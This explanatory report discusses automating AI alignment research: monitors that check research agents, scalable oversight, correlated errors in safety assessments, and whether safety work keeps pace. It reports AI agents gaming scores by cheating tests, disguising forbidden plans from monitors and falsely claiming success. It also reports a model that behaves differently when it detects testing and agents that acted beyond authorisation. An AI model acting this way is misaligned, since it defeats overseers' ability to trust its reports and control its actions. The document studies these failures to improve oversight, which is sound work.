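When agents produce more than people can read, a lab can have other AI systems read it first. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks code before an engineer merges it. The August experiment, in which agents trained faults such as deception out of small models, used a more elaborate review system. The agents proposed 1,601 methods and could raise their scores by cheating.

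### How the August experiment checked its agents

For the first check, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper on its method before training anything. The paper had to include the agent's reasons for trying the method, at least five references, the data and the training settings, but no results. The system stored the paper in a form that nobody could change and later attached the same text to the result, so the agent could not invent a flattering explanation after it received its score. People could also read the papers to learn how each method worked, since nobody could have rerun so many.

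A monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 then read the code. It approved a method only if the training data included no benchmark material and did not come from the agent itself or from any larger or frontier model. Without these rules, an agent could have raised its score by training on the benchmark or on answers from a better model.

Another monitor compared the code with the paper. It rejected the method if the code did something materially different, or if the paper left out a detail a reader would need to repeat the experiment. Approval covered only that exact version of the code, and the scoring program would not score any other. The researchers used the computer's operating system, rather than a monitor's judgement, to keep agents away from the held-out test questions.

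Finally, after each run, an AI system checked the record of everything the agents had done, including their written reasoning. The records were too long for a model to read at once, so the system split each one into equal chunks. Claude Sonnet 5 rated every chunk from 1, for legitimate research, to 5, for a cheat the agent had carried out. Each record took the rating of its most suspicious chunk, and a rating of 4 or more counted as an attempt to cheat, even if the attempt failed or the agent abandoned it. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged record in full.

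That second reading matters because a long record has many chances for a false alarm. If the first reader wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent chunks, an innocent record with 40 chunks has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. A lab that acted on the first reading alone would therefore accuse many honest agents.

The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark and tried to keep the monitor from noticing. In eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan in its proposal. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

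Resubmitting a model is the mildest of these offences, and a lab could make it pointless by averaging several scores for each method. The other 13 cases (0.8% of the total) are more worrying because the agents were trying to deceive a reviewer.

### Cheating that the monitors may have missed

The monitors caught cheating in 39 methods, or 2.4% of the total. The true number depends on what share of attempts they catch. It would be about 49 (3%) if they catch 80% of attempts, and 195 (12%) if they catch 20%.

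The missed attempts would also look more like honest research than the caught ones, so the finding that no reported method came from cheating is less certain than it sounds. The Petri audits give it some independent support, because the methods also worked there, and an agent that had merely copied the format of a benchmark would probably have done badly.

Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Some wrote out their plans in reasoning that the monitor could read. An agent that optimized harder for its score could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs, and might not write down its reasons. The monitors and agents were all Claude models, so the monitors may have shared the agents' blind spots.

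An AI reviewer can also miss something that a person would see at once. A judge model that grades answers for harm will give babble a good grade, because babble is harmless. The researchers anticipated this for their week-long runs on larger models and added a rule that catches babble without a judge. The rule treats an answer as babble if it has fewer than three words, or if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct.

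Planted flaws can be used to test both human and AI reviewers. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes a randomised trial that does this. Researchers take a real answer from an AI system and make a second version with a flaw subtle enough that people tend to miss it. Each evaluator sees one version, without knowing which, and some evaluators get help from an AI assistant. If those with help find more of the flaws, the assistant is useful. In an earlier experiment of this type, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read criticism written by a model.

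The trial has weaknesses, some of which Leike's audience raised. An evaluator might notice only that somebody had altered the text. An assistant built on the model that planted the flaw might also find the flaw unusually easily, because it can recognize the kind that model tends to plant.

The agent that did the work should not be the one to review it. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified immediately when asked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, suggests in the same article that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work, because the training would penalise them for it. A separate copy instructed to look for faults does not have this disincentive.

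A separate reviewer can still steer agents toward changes that don't help. In one August trial, agents could proceed with a method only if a judge model rated it novel enough. On power seeking, the winning method's novelty score rose from 42 to 66 out of 100, and the method did much better in the Petri audit. But on sycophancy, the novelty score rose from 39 to 64, and the method did worse.

### Why errors may get past every reviewer

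The August monitors mostly enforced rules that somebody could write down, and benchmarks measured whether a method worked. Bowkis and colleagues consider the harder case, in which agents help produce an overall safety assessment. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is scheming and people review everything.

Their argument begins with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Someone has to decide what a test on a small model implies about a large one, how to combine many such findings, and which research to pursue next. Scientists have often got such judgements wrong. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

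Physics recovered because further experiments exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, since a lab that wrongly believes a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. This part of the argument is most convincing for very capable models. With today's models, labs learn from failures, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour is often easy to catch because the models' written reasoning shows their intentions.

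These problems would affect human researchers too. The paper gives five reasons why errors in agents' work should be harder to find.

One problem is that training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose agents write 100 papers, of which 70 are sound, 27 have flaws that reviewers catch, and three have flaws that reviewers miss. Reviewers approve 73 papers, and about 4% of those are flawed. Now suppose further training eliminates every flaw that reviewers can catch, but nine of the 27 papers end up with flaws that they can't. Reviewers now approve all 100. The agents have improved, since 88 papers are sound instead of 70, but the number of flawed papers that reviewers approve has risen from three to 12.

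There is good evidence that models try to make failed work look successful. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, according to figures the paper takes from the companies' own reports. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in ordinary use, where AI systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks. People caught these cases, so they show that agents have this tendency but not how often a careful reviewer would miss it.

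Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who has only checked human work might not look at file names. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice, so a test could reveal its origin even if its file names were harmless. Mistakes like the file name are easy to fix once somebody has seen one, and a lab could add them to a monitor's instructions.

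Some future arguments may be impossible for people to understand, because they rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and it matters least for labs' current agents, whose papers experts can read and reject.

Shared weights are a more immediate problem. When separate groups of people study a question, they make different mistakes and criticise one another. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argued that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose this protection. The August agents tended to take similar approaches, and 95% of their methods on power seeking used the same general type of training. But Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the published research the agents had read, and people who had read the same papers might have made similar choices.

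The last reason is the number of papers. A larger collection leaves less time to check each paper and contains more connections that a reviewer might need to know about. Ten papers form 45 pairs, any of which might share a hidden weakness, while 1,000 papers form almost 500,000 pairs. Reading faster would not solve this, because a shared weakness may only be apparent when someone compares the papers.

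All five problems get worse if agents also invent the measures, because every experiment that uses a flawed score inherits the flaw.

### When every study is right and the conclusion is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues separate errors in individual results from errors in combining them. For example, a study might conclude that a model has become less deceptive when it has only learned to recognise the test. Reviewers can look for that error by examining the study. But even if every study is correct and reports its uncertainty accurately, someone can still make an error by combining the results as if they were independent. A reviewer could check each paper perfectly and still miss this.

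The paper's example is ten studies that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave. The paper does not quantify the effect of a shared assumption, but a small calculation shows how much it can matter.

Suppose each of ten studies reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe, and all ten report "safe". If the studies are independent, the chance of this is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, for a safe model and 0.3^10, or about 0.000006, for an unsafe one. The evidence therefore favours safety by about 59,000 to 1.

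Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption shared by all ten is false, and that in that case each study reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whatever the model is like. The chance of ten "safe" reports from a safe model is still 0.35. For a dangerous model it becomes

0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035

The evidence now favours safety by only 10 to 1. If the lab initially put the risk at 20% (odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety), ten independent studies would lower it to 0.0004%. With the shared assumption, the studies would lower it only to 2.4% (odds of 40 to 1), which is nearly 6,000 times higher.

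| Studies, all reporting "safe" | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After about five studies, more of the same kind add almost nothing. If *q* is the chance that the shared assumption is false, the evidence cannot favour safety by more than 1/*q* to 1, however many studies agree. A lab with thousands of agents could produce the hundred studies in the last row within weeks, but this would not make it any safer.

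Testing the assumption would help far more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk from the same ten studies would fall to about 0.25%. Basing five of the studies on a different assumption, with an independent 10% chance of being false, would lower the risk to 0.27%. So a lab should want its agents to use different methods, and it may be worth paying for a second model from another company or for a human team that uses its own methods.

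The answer depends almost entirely on *q*, which somebody has to choose. If *q* were 30% instead of 10%, the risk would be 7%. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internals, but others may be unknown to everyone. A shared assumption can also suddenly become false. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

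Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems face a similar problem, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a diagram these engineers use to record which pieces of evidence depend on which. An AI reviewer could help draw one by listing the assumptions in a thousand papers, which would take a person years, but it might leave out an assumption that it makes itself. An agent could also select a few key papers so that there is less evidence to combine, but the lab would have to trust the selection.

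### What people can judge well

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people judge most of the relevant research fairly well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* he sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number. Normal science, as he calls it, has no single number to improve, but experiments can contradict a bad theory and mathematicians can find errors in a proof. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, has none of these checks, so people can only think about it and argue, and they often go on disagreeing.

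On this view, much of alignment research is normal science. Researchers can run experiments at computer speed and examine or alter any part of the model they study, which no biologist can do with a brain. Carlsmith therefore expects labs to be able to automate this part first. They could then use a great deal of automated experimental work to improve how people evaluate the conceptual part.

He suggests several experiments. Researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find them. They could also ask for forecasts of events that happened after the model's training data ended. In each case somebody already knows the answer, so researchers can check whether a method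 of review leads people to it.

Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge a piece of work by its content alone. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one. Similarly, a lab could study how an agent generally behaves to decide how far to trust work it can't check. It might train an agent on easy problems, then test whether the agent stays honest on harder ones that people can still check. If so, that would be some evidence that the agent would also be honest on problems too hard for anyone to check.

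Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody using this same approach can confirm that honesty carries over to the hardest problems, because that would require checking the answers. Carlsmith similarly accepts that an agent pretending to be honest would make the evidence unreliable.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement of risk. But he is "cautiously optimistic" that labs can build an AI researcher as good as the best people without major conceptual advances, and that this researcher could then help with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone could safely confirm that the AI researcher was good enough.

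The study by Kirgis and colleagues offers some support for Carlsmith's view of experimental work. Its two reviewers found the central mistakes in the agents' papers. But both had already spent months on the questions, and a lab with hundreds of such papers would have few reviewers who knew the subject that well.

### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Leike's case for using AI reviewers depends on the claim that judging research is easier than producing it. He extends this argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* by sorting tasks into levels. People can judge first-level tasks unaided. They can judge second-level tasks with help from an assistant trained only on first-level tasks. An assistant trained on second-level tasks then helps them judge the third level, and so on.

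Checking code can take more than one level of review. If a bug is hard to demonstrate, the assistant that finds it might have to write a complicated test, and the person would need another assistant to check that test. For research, the second level would let a lab obtain any work that has no flaw a person could confirm once it was pointed out. Leike thought this level alone would let researchers make a lot of progress.

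He also described the main problem, which is knowing when to trust the assistant. If an assistant could tell which tasks people could check, it might do honest work on those and cut corners on the rest. He did not know how to prevent this.

In the forum thread for *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's original plan, a commenter rejected the claim that judging research is easier than producing it. The commenter argued that choosing the research that looks best to a reviewer also means choosing whatever best fools the reviewer, so judging is no longer the easier task. Another participant replied that this depends on the field. They said judging is much easier than producing in mathematics and often in physics, while some fields depend entirely on complicated judgements, and alignment seems to be somewhere in between.

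That reply fits the evidence better than either general claim. A reviewer can quickly confirm a bug or a circular measure once someone points it out, but to confirm that ten studies share no false assumption, the reviewer would have to know about every assumption that might matter.

In January 2026, Leike argued that people could still review the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. He accepts that errors shared by many agents are a worry, but he expects people to keep checking the important results for some time, so they could notice a repeated error and tell the agents to avoid it. This would work for errors that people can recognise, such as a badly chosen dataset, but less well for assumptions they share with the agents.

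### Debate, decomposition and condensation

Researchers have proposed several methods of scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won. Suppose one argues that a training method has made a model more honest, and the other replies that the judge model graded too leniently. The first defends the grades, the second picks the transcript it considers most clearly misgraded, and the person reads that transcript instead of all 10,000. The hope is that a false claim must have a weak point and that an opponent trying to win will find it.

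Debate works best for an argument that collapses if one step is false. A safety assessment is seldom like that. Its parts are probabilities, and the debaters may dispute how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, which is the kind of question people judge badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes this objection, and one of its co-authors, Geoffrey Irving, helped to propose debate in 2018.

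Decomposition divides a hard question into easier ones. For example, to judge whether an audit shows that a model is safe, one reviewer might check that the code ran every scenario, another might check a sample of the grades, and a third might check whether the scenarios resemble real use. People or AI systems answer each part, and someone combines the answers. The method helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

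Decomposition still leaves some parts fuzzy, such as whether the scenarios resemble real use, and errors can build up when the answers are combined. If a conclusion needs 20 correct answers and reviewers independently get each one right 95% of the time, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. If the answers are correlated, the lab also needs to know how. Carlsmith doubts that decomposition can make up for missing expertise, and gives the example of a large team of untrained online workers trying to evaluate new research in string theory.

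The third method is to condense a large body of research into a few results. Bowkis and colleagues call this compactification and propose it as a subject for future research. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of a much larger collection. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, and labs could train agents to raise that score. People could then read ten papers closely instead of skimming 1,000.

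A good score would mean that the short version was faithful to the long one. If the original studies all relied on a false assumption, a faithful short version would too, and the second agent would correctly predict the false conclusions. People might be more likely to notice the assumption in ten papers than in 1,000, but the score would give them no reason to look for it. Cruder summaries can fail in simpler ways, as METR found in the Hugging Face investigation.

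Leike's team at Anthropic worked on scalable oversight in 2025 but made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. According to *Alignment is not solved*, the team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that add reasoning could not help. If so, the result may reflect the choice of tasks as much as the methods. The essay doesn't report separate results for debate and decomposition.

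AI reviewers did better in the August experiment, but they had the simpler task of checking whether code broke a specific rule or differed from its description. A lab can use them for such checks now, as long as it keeps testing them with planted violations.

For the harder judgements, Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that are hard for most people but easy for a specialist. Non-specialists would judge the work with different kinds of AI help, and comparing their answers with the specialist's would show which kind made them most accurate. They also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. A lab that ran the contest with its own papers and reviewers would learn which kinds of error its reviewers tend to miss, and could assign its most experienced people to look for those.

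## Can safety research keep up with the growth of the work?

Better reviewing helps a safety team keep up only while the team's work grows no faster than its capacity. In 2026, the work was growing for several reasons.

### What makes the work grow

Labs are training more models, including some that customers never see. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Unreleased models still need testing, because they can do damage inside the company if staff use them. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, then cancelled its release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The newer model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argued that the release cycle had become too fast. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves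 from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers, so a single model can need more than one review.

Agents are doing more of the work inside labs. OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents had done less work than people. If both comparisons use the same measure, agent work more than tripled relative to human work over the summer. Researchers were also giving agents longer tasks, which leave longer records to read.

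More agent activity probably means more alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system sends likely breaches of critical security boundaries to staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If every alert takes the full 30 minutes, one person can handle 16 in an eight-hour shift. A lab with 48 alerts per shift would need three people on duty, or six if agent activity doubled and alerts rose in proportion.

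Tests also become less useful over time. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have to adapt their benchmarks to each model, because the tasks become easier as models become more capable. A test can also lose its value because the model recognises it. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), outside testers found that, about half the time, GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it was told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

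People who assess the whole field also have trouble keeping up. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl were publishing an early update because they thought a yearly report was too slow (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, 2025).

Finally, labs have incidents to investigate. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Outside investigators are also busier, and METR's *Featured Research* lists five company reviews and investigations between March and August 2026.

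### Why no single number measures the work

A lab could count models, hours of agent work, alerts or incidents, but these grow at different rates. It can't sensibly add them up, because testing a new model may take weeks while dismissing an alert may take minutes.

The number of models is also a questionable measure of the work. In its *june 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to find misalignment risks than assessing one model when it is publicly released. If four labs each had two such assessments a year, there would be eight a year however many models they trained. But each assessment would have more to cover as the number of models grew, so the total work could still increase.

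Measuring how fast models improve doesn't solve the problem. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). METR based this estimate on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. In the podcast discussion *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun considered Lambert's more general objection that nobody can measure the frontier.

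OpenAI has proposed measuring capability with perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss the improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"). Even with a perfect measure of capability, a lab would not know how many hours of safety work each improvement creates. A somewhat better model might need only the old tests or a new one that takes a year to invent.

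### How far hiring can go

Even without a measured growth rate for its work, a lab can calculate how fast that work could grow before hiring falls behind. Suppose the number of safety researchers grows by 21% a year, the rough rate from the 2025 field dataset, and so doubles in ln 2/ln 1.21, or about 3.6 years. If the work grows by a factor of *g* each year, the work per researcher after *t* years is (*g*/1.21)^*t* times its starting level.

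| Growth in work | Work per person after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 21% a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% a year | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Doubles each year | 1.7 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Triples each year | 2.5 | 15 | 94 |

Hiring alone is enough if the work grows by 21% a year or less. Work that depends on the number of labs, such as arranging company-wide assessments, may grow that slowly. The work of reading agents' records is very unlikely to, given how fast agent work grew at OpenAI in 2026.

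Faster hiring would make little difference. If the number of researchers grew by 35% a year and the work doubled annually, each person would still have about 3.3 times as much to do after three years. Transferring staff from other teams, as Anthropic has done, gives a lab some time. If a transfer doubles the team, and the team then grows by 21% a year while the work doubles annually, the load per person returns to its old level in about 17 months.

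Agents would have to make up the difference. For each person to handle 4.5 times as much work, agents would need to take over 78% of it without creating any new work for people. If checking the agents' work takes people 5% of the time the whole job used to take, that share rises to 83%. With that much checking, each person could handle at most 20 times as much, so work that doubled every year would outgrow the team after about six years even if agents did everything else.

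The calculation wrongly treats all staff and all work as interchangeable. A lab may have enough people to answer alerts but nobody who can design a better test for deception.

### Which research will speed up first

Agents also speed up capability research, which gives safety teams more to check. Suppose capability research becomes ten times faster in 2030, but safety research doesn't until 2032. In those two years, capability researchers would make as much progress as they would have made in 20 years at the old pace, while safety researchers would make two years' worth.

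The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. It scores five areas of capability research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that automation should help more. The table gives the weight of each factor and the average scores.

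| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Short of labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
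| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, scores highest, at 7.35. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, because progress is hard to verify and depends on new ideas. Better pretraining algorithms are the exception among the capability areas. They score 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because researchers there are short of compute and extra labour helps less.

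Safety research has a lower average than capability research mostly because its feedback is less clear. If its feedback were equally clear, its average would rise to about 6.4 and the gap would almost disappear. The forecaster therefore recommends making more safety problems scorable. The gap also depends on the weight given to a shortage of compute, and raising that weight from 2.5 to about 5.4 would make the two averages equal.

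The forecaster spent about a week on the model and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. The scores combine personal judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and the weights are uncertain. The model also leaves out partial automation, delays caused by people, and the possibility that a more capable AI would speed up every area at about the same time. One reader objected that the model assumes capability research needs little taste or creativity, although ideas such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, opened up new lines of progress. The forecaster agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if the next advances came from outside the current approach.

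Capability research has since sped up measurably. METR attributes roughly 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, though Infobae notes this figure is very uncertain. Alignment research has no comparable index, so nobody can say how much AI has accelerated it.

Another reason to expect a gap, according to Chen and colleagues, is that harder faults need much longer experiments than the half-hour attempts of August, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Rare faults make the delay worse. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, researchers need about 3,000 runs for each version of each model. A hundred agents working in parallel could finish them in 15 hours if each run took half an hour, but would need 90 days if each run took three days.

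They suggest several ways to shorten the wait, all of which are still proposals. Researchers could train a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone tries it, or look for short tests that reliably predict the results of long ones. They could also use the faults of past models to forecast those of the next, and prepare tests in advance. When a new fault appears, an automated system could turn a few examples into a test.

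### Who gets the AI labour

Even if agents are equally good at alignment and capabilities research, a lab has to decide which they work on. Critics of the plan to automate alignment research expect labs to assign AI labour as they now assign people, with most of it going to capabilities. A lab that thought alignment deserved most of its human-level AI workers could already assign most of its human researchers to alignment. Labs don't do this, saying they have to stay competitive. The first lab to build human-level AI will probably be only months ahead of its closest rival, so it could still give the same reason.

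Labs could answer that today's models are not very dangerous and that safety will get more priority when the danger is greater. The critics would find this more convincing if the labs gave safety more priority now. OpenAI's handling of its 2023 compute pledge supports the critics' scepticism.

But safety research may not need most of a lab's labour. If a lab always gives it 5%, safety labour grows as fast as the lab's total labour. Safety may also gain more from each additional worker, because it is often short of labour rather than compute, and theorists can work on parts of the problem with hardly any experiments. The forecast's scores for compute and labour fit this view.

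The effect could be large. In the production function with an elasticity of 1, *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*), suppose the weight of labour, *a*, is 0.8 for safety research and 0.4 for capability research. Ten times the labour with the same compute then raises safety output 6.3-fold and capability output 2.5-fold. These weights are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Safety's advantage would shrink if the most important safety work turned out to be cataloguing a model's features or watching agents for days, which both need a lot of compute.

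Anthropic's own figures partly support both sides. In the sample week in July, safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research was twice its share of all research compute, so the company did not divide AI labour in the same proportions as its research compute overall. But safety still received only about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research.

Commercial interest also affects which problems a lab studies. A company that sells agents has good reason to stop them from obeying instructions hidden in a web page. It has less reason to study a fault that doesn't yet cause trouble for customers. A lab that funds alignment only where misalignment interferes with its products would not study such faults.

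### Slowing the work down

A lab can also slow the growth of the work instead of enlarging the team. In the headcount example, if the work grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, each person would have 1.9 times as much to do after three years, rather than 4.5 times. A single delay has a much smaller effect. If the work doubles every year and development resumes at its old pace, a six-week postponement like Anthropic's reduces the work at any later date by about 8%. A delay can help more if the team spends it building better tests.

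The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government or industry first specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed this threshold would have an incentive to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The same decision would therefore slow the growth of the work and add people to do it.

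The plan depends on outsiders knowing how far automation has gone. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about this and Congress to require reports on incidents and risk management. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Companies may resist publishing more about their automation. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's findings partly by saying the details would show others how to go faster.

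In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making the pace of training depend more directly on evidence of safety. Its guidelines call for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The measures include tracking whether a model recognises tests and setting limits beyond which training could not go ahead.

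If a lab kept to such a rule, slow safety research would automatically slow training. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said its new requirements were slowing model releases. But safety cases also create work. The guidelines call for manual review of training data, for example, and someone has to judge whether the finished argument is good enough, which is itself a fuzzy task.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed a set level. At the first level, the test would be whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

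Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, which he and Wiblin have published, he argued that labs should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) describes the proposed slowdown as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress, meaning research into better ways of building and training the most capable models.

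Christiano thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues at its present pace. He calls such numbers subjective and says no model can supply them. He sees no evidence that progress will slow on its own in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. A slowdown before then would let people test those AI reviewers while they can still check the answers themselves.

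### Cost and competition

Pausing experiments on the newest models can delay the safety research that the pause is meant to help. OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security. Safety research was also delayed. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, but still had to move it to more secure systems, along with its other projects, before it could resume.

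Slowing down would also do harm outside the labs. Schneider and colleagues ask how many cancer treatments an 18-month pause would delay. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm, especially if governments write the rules badly, so they favour measures that would still be worth having if automated research proved less dangerous than feared.

Competition makes each lab reluctant to be the first to slow down. Rodriguez points out that rivals can use every week of a company's delay to win its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company now says that it paused training without knowing whether other labs had similar standards, and that the pause put it at a disadvantage against competitors.

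The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that a lab will sometimes accept that disadvantage. But they lasted only weeks, so they don't show what either company would do if a rival took the lead during a longer pause. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI has called for international standards for this reason, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. It plans to form a standards body with Google and Anthropic by early 2027, thezvi reports, but companies that don't join could still benefit from its members' delays.

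If a lab builds a very powerful model and holds it back, someone may also steal the model or the methods behind it. Christiano fears this would make a late slowdown especially harmful, because the lab would then be racing a rival that might take fewer precautions. thezvi thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up during a pause, but agrees that stolen models could be a much bigger problem. Christiano sees the risk of theft as a reason to improve security before the most dangerous models exist. Security engineers would do much of that work, and a lab can transfer them from its product teams faster than it can train new alignment researchers.
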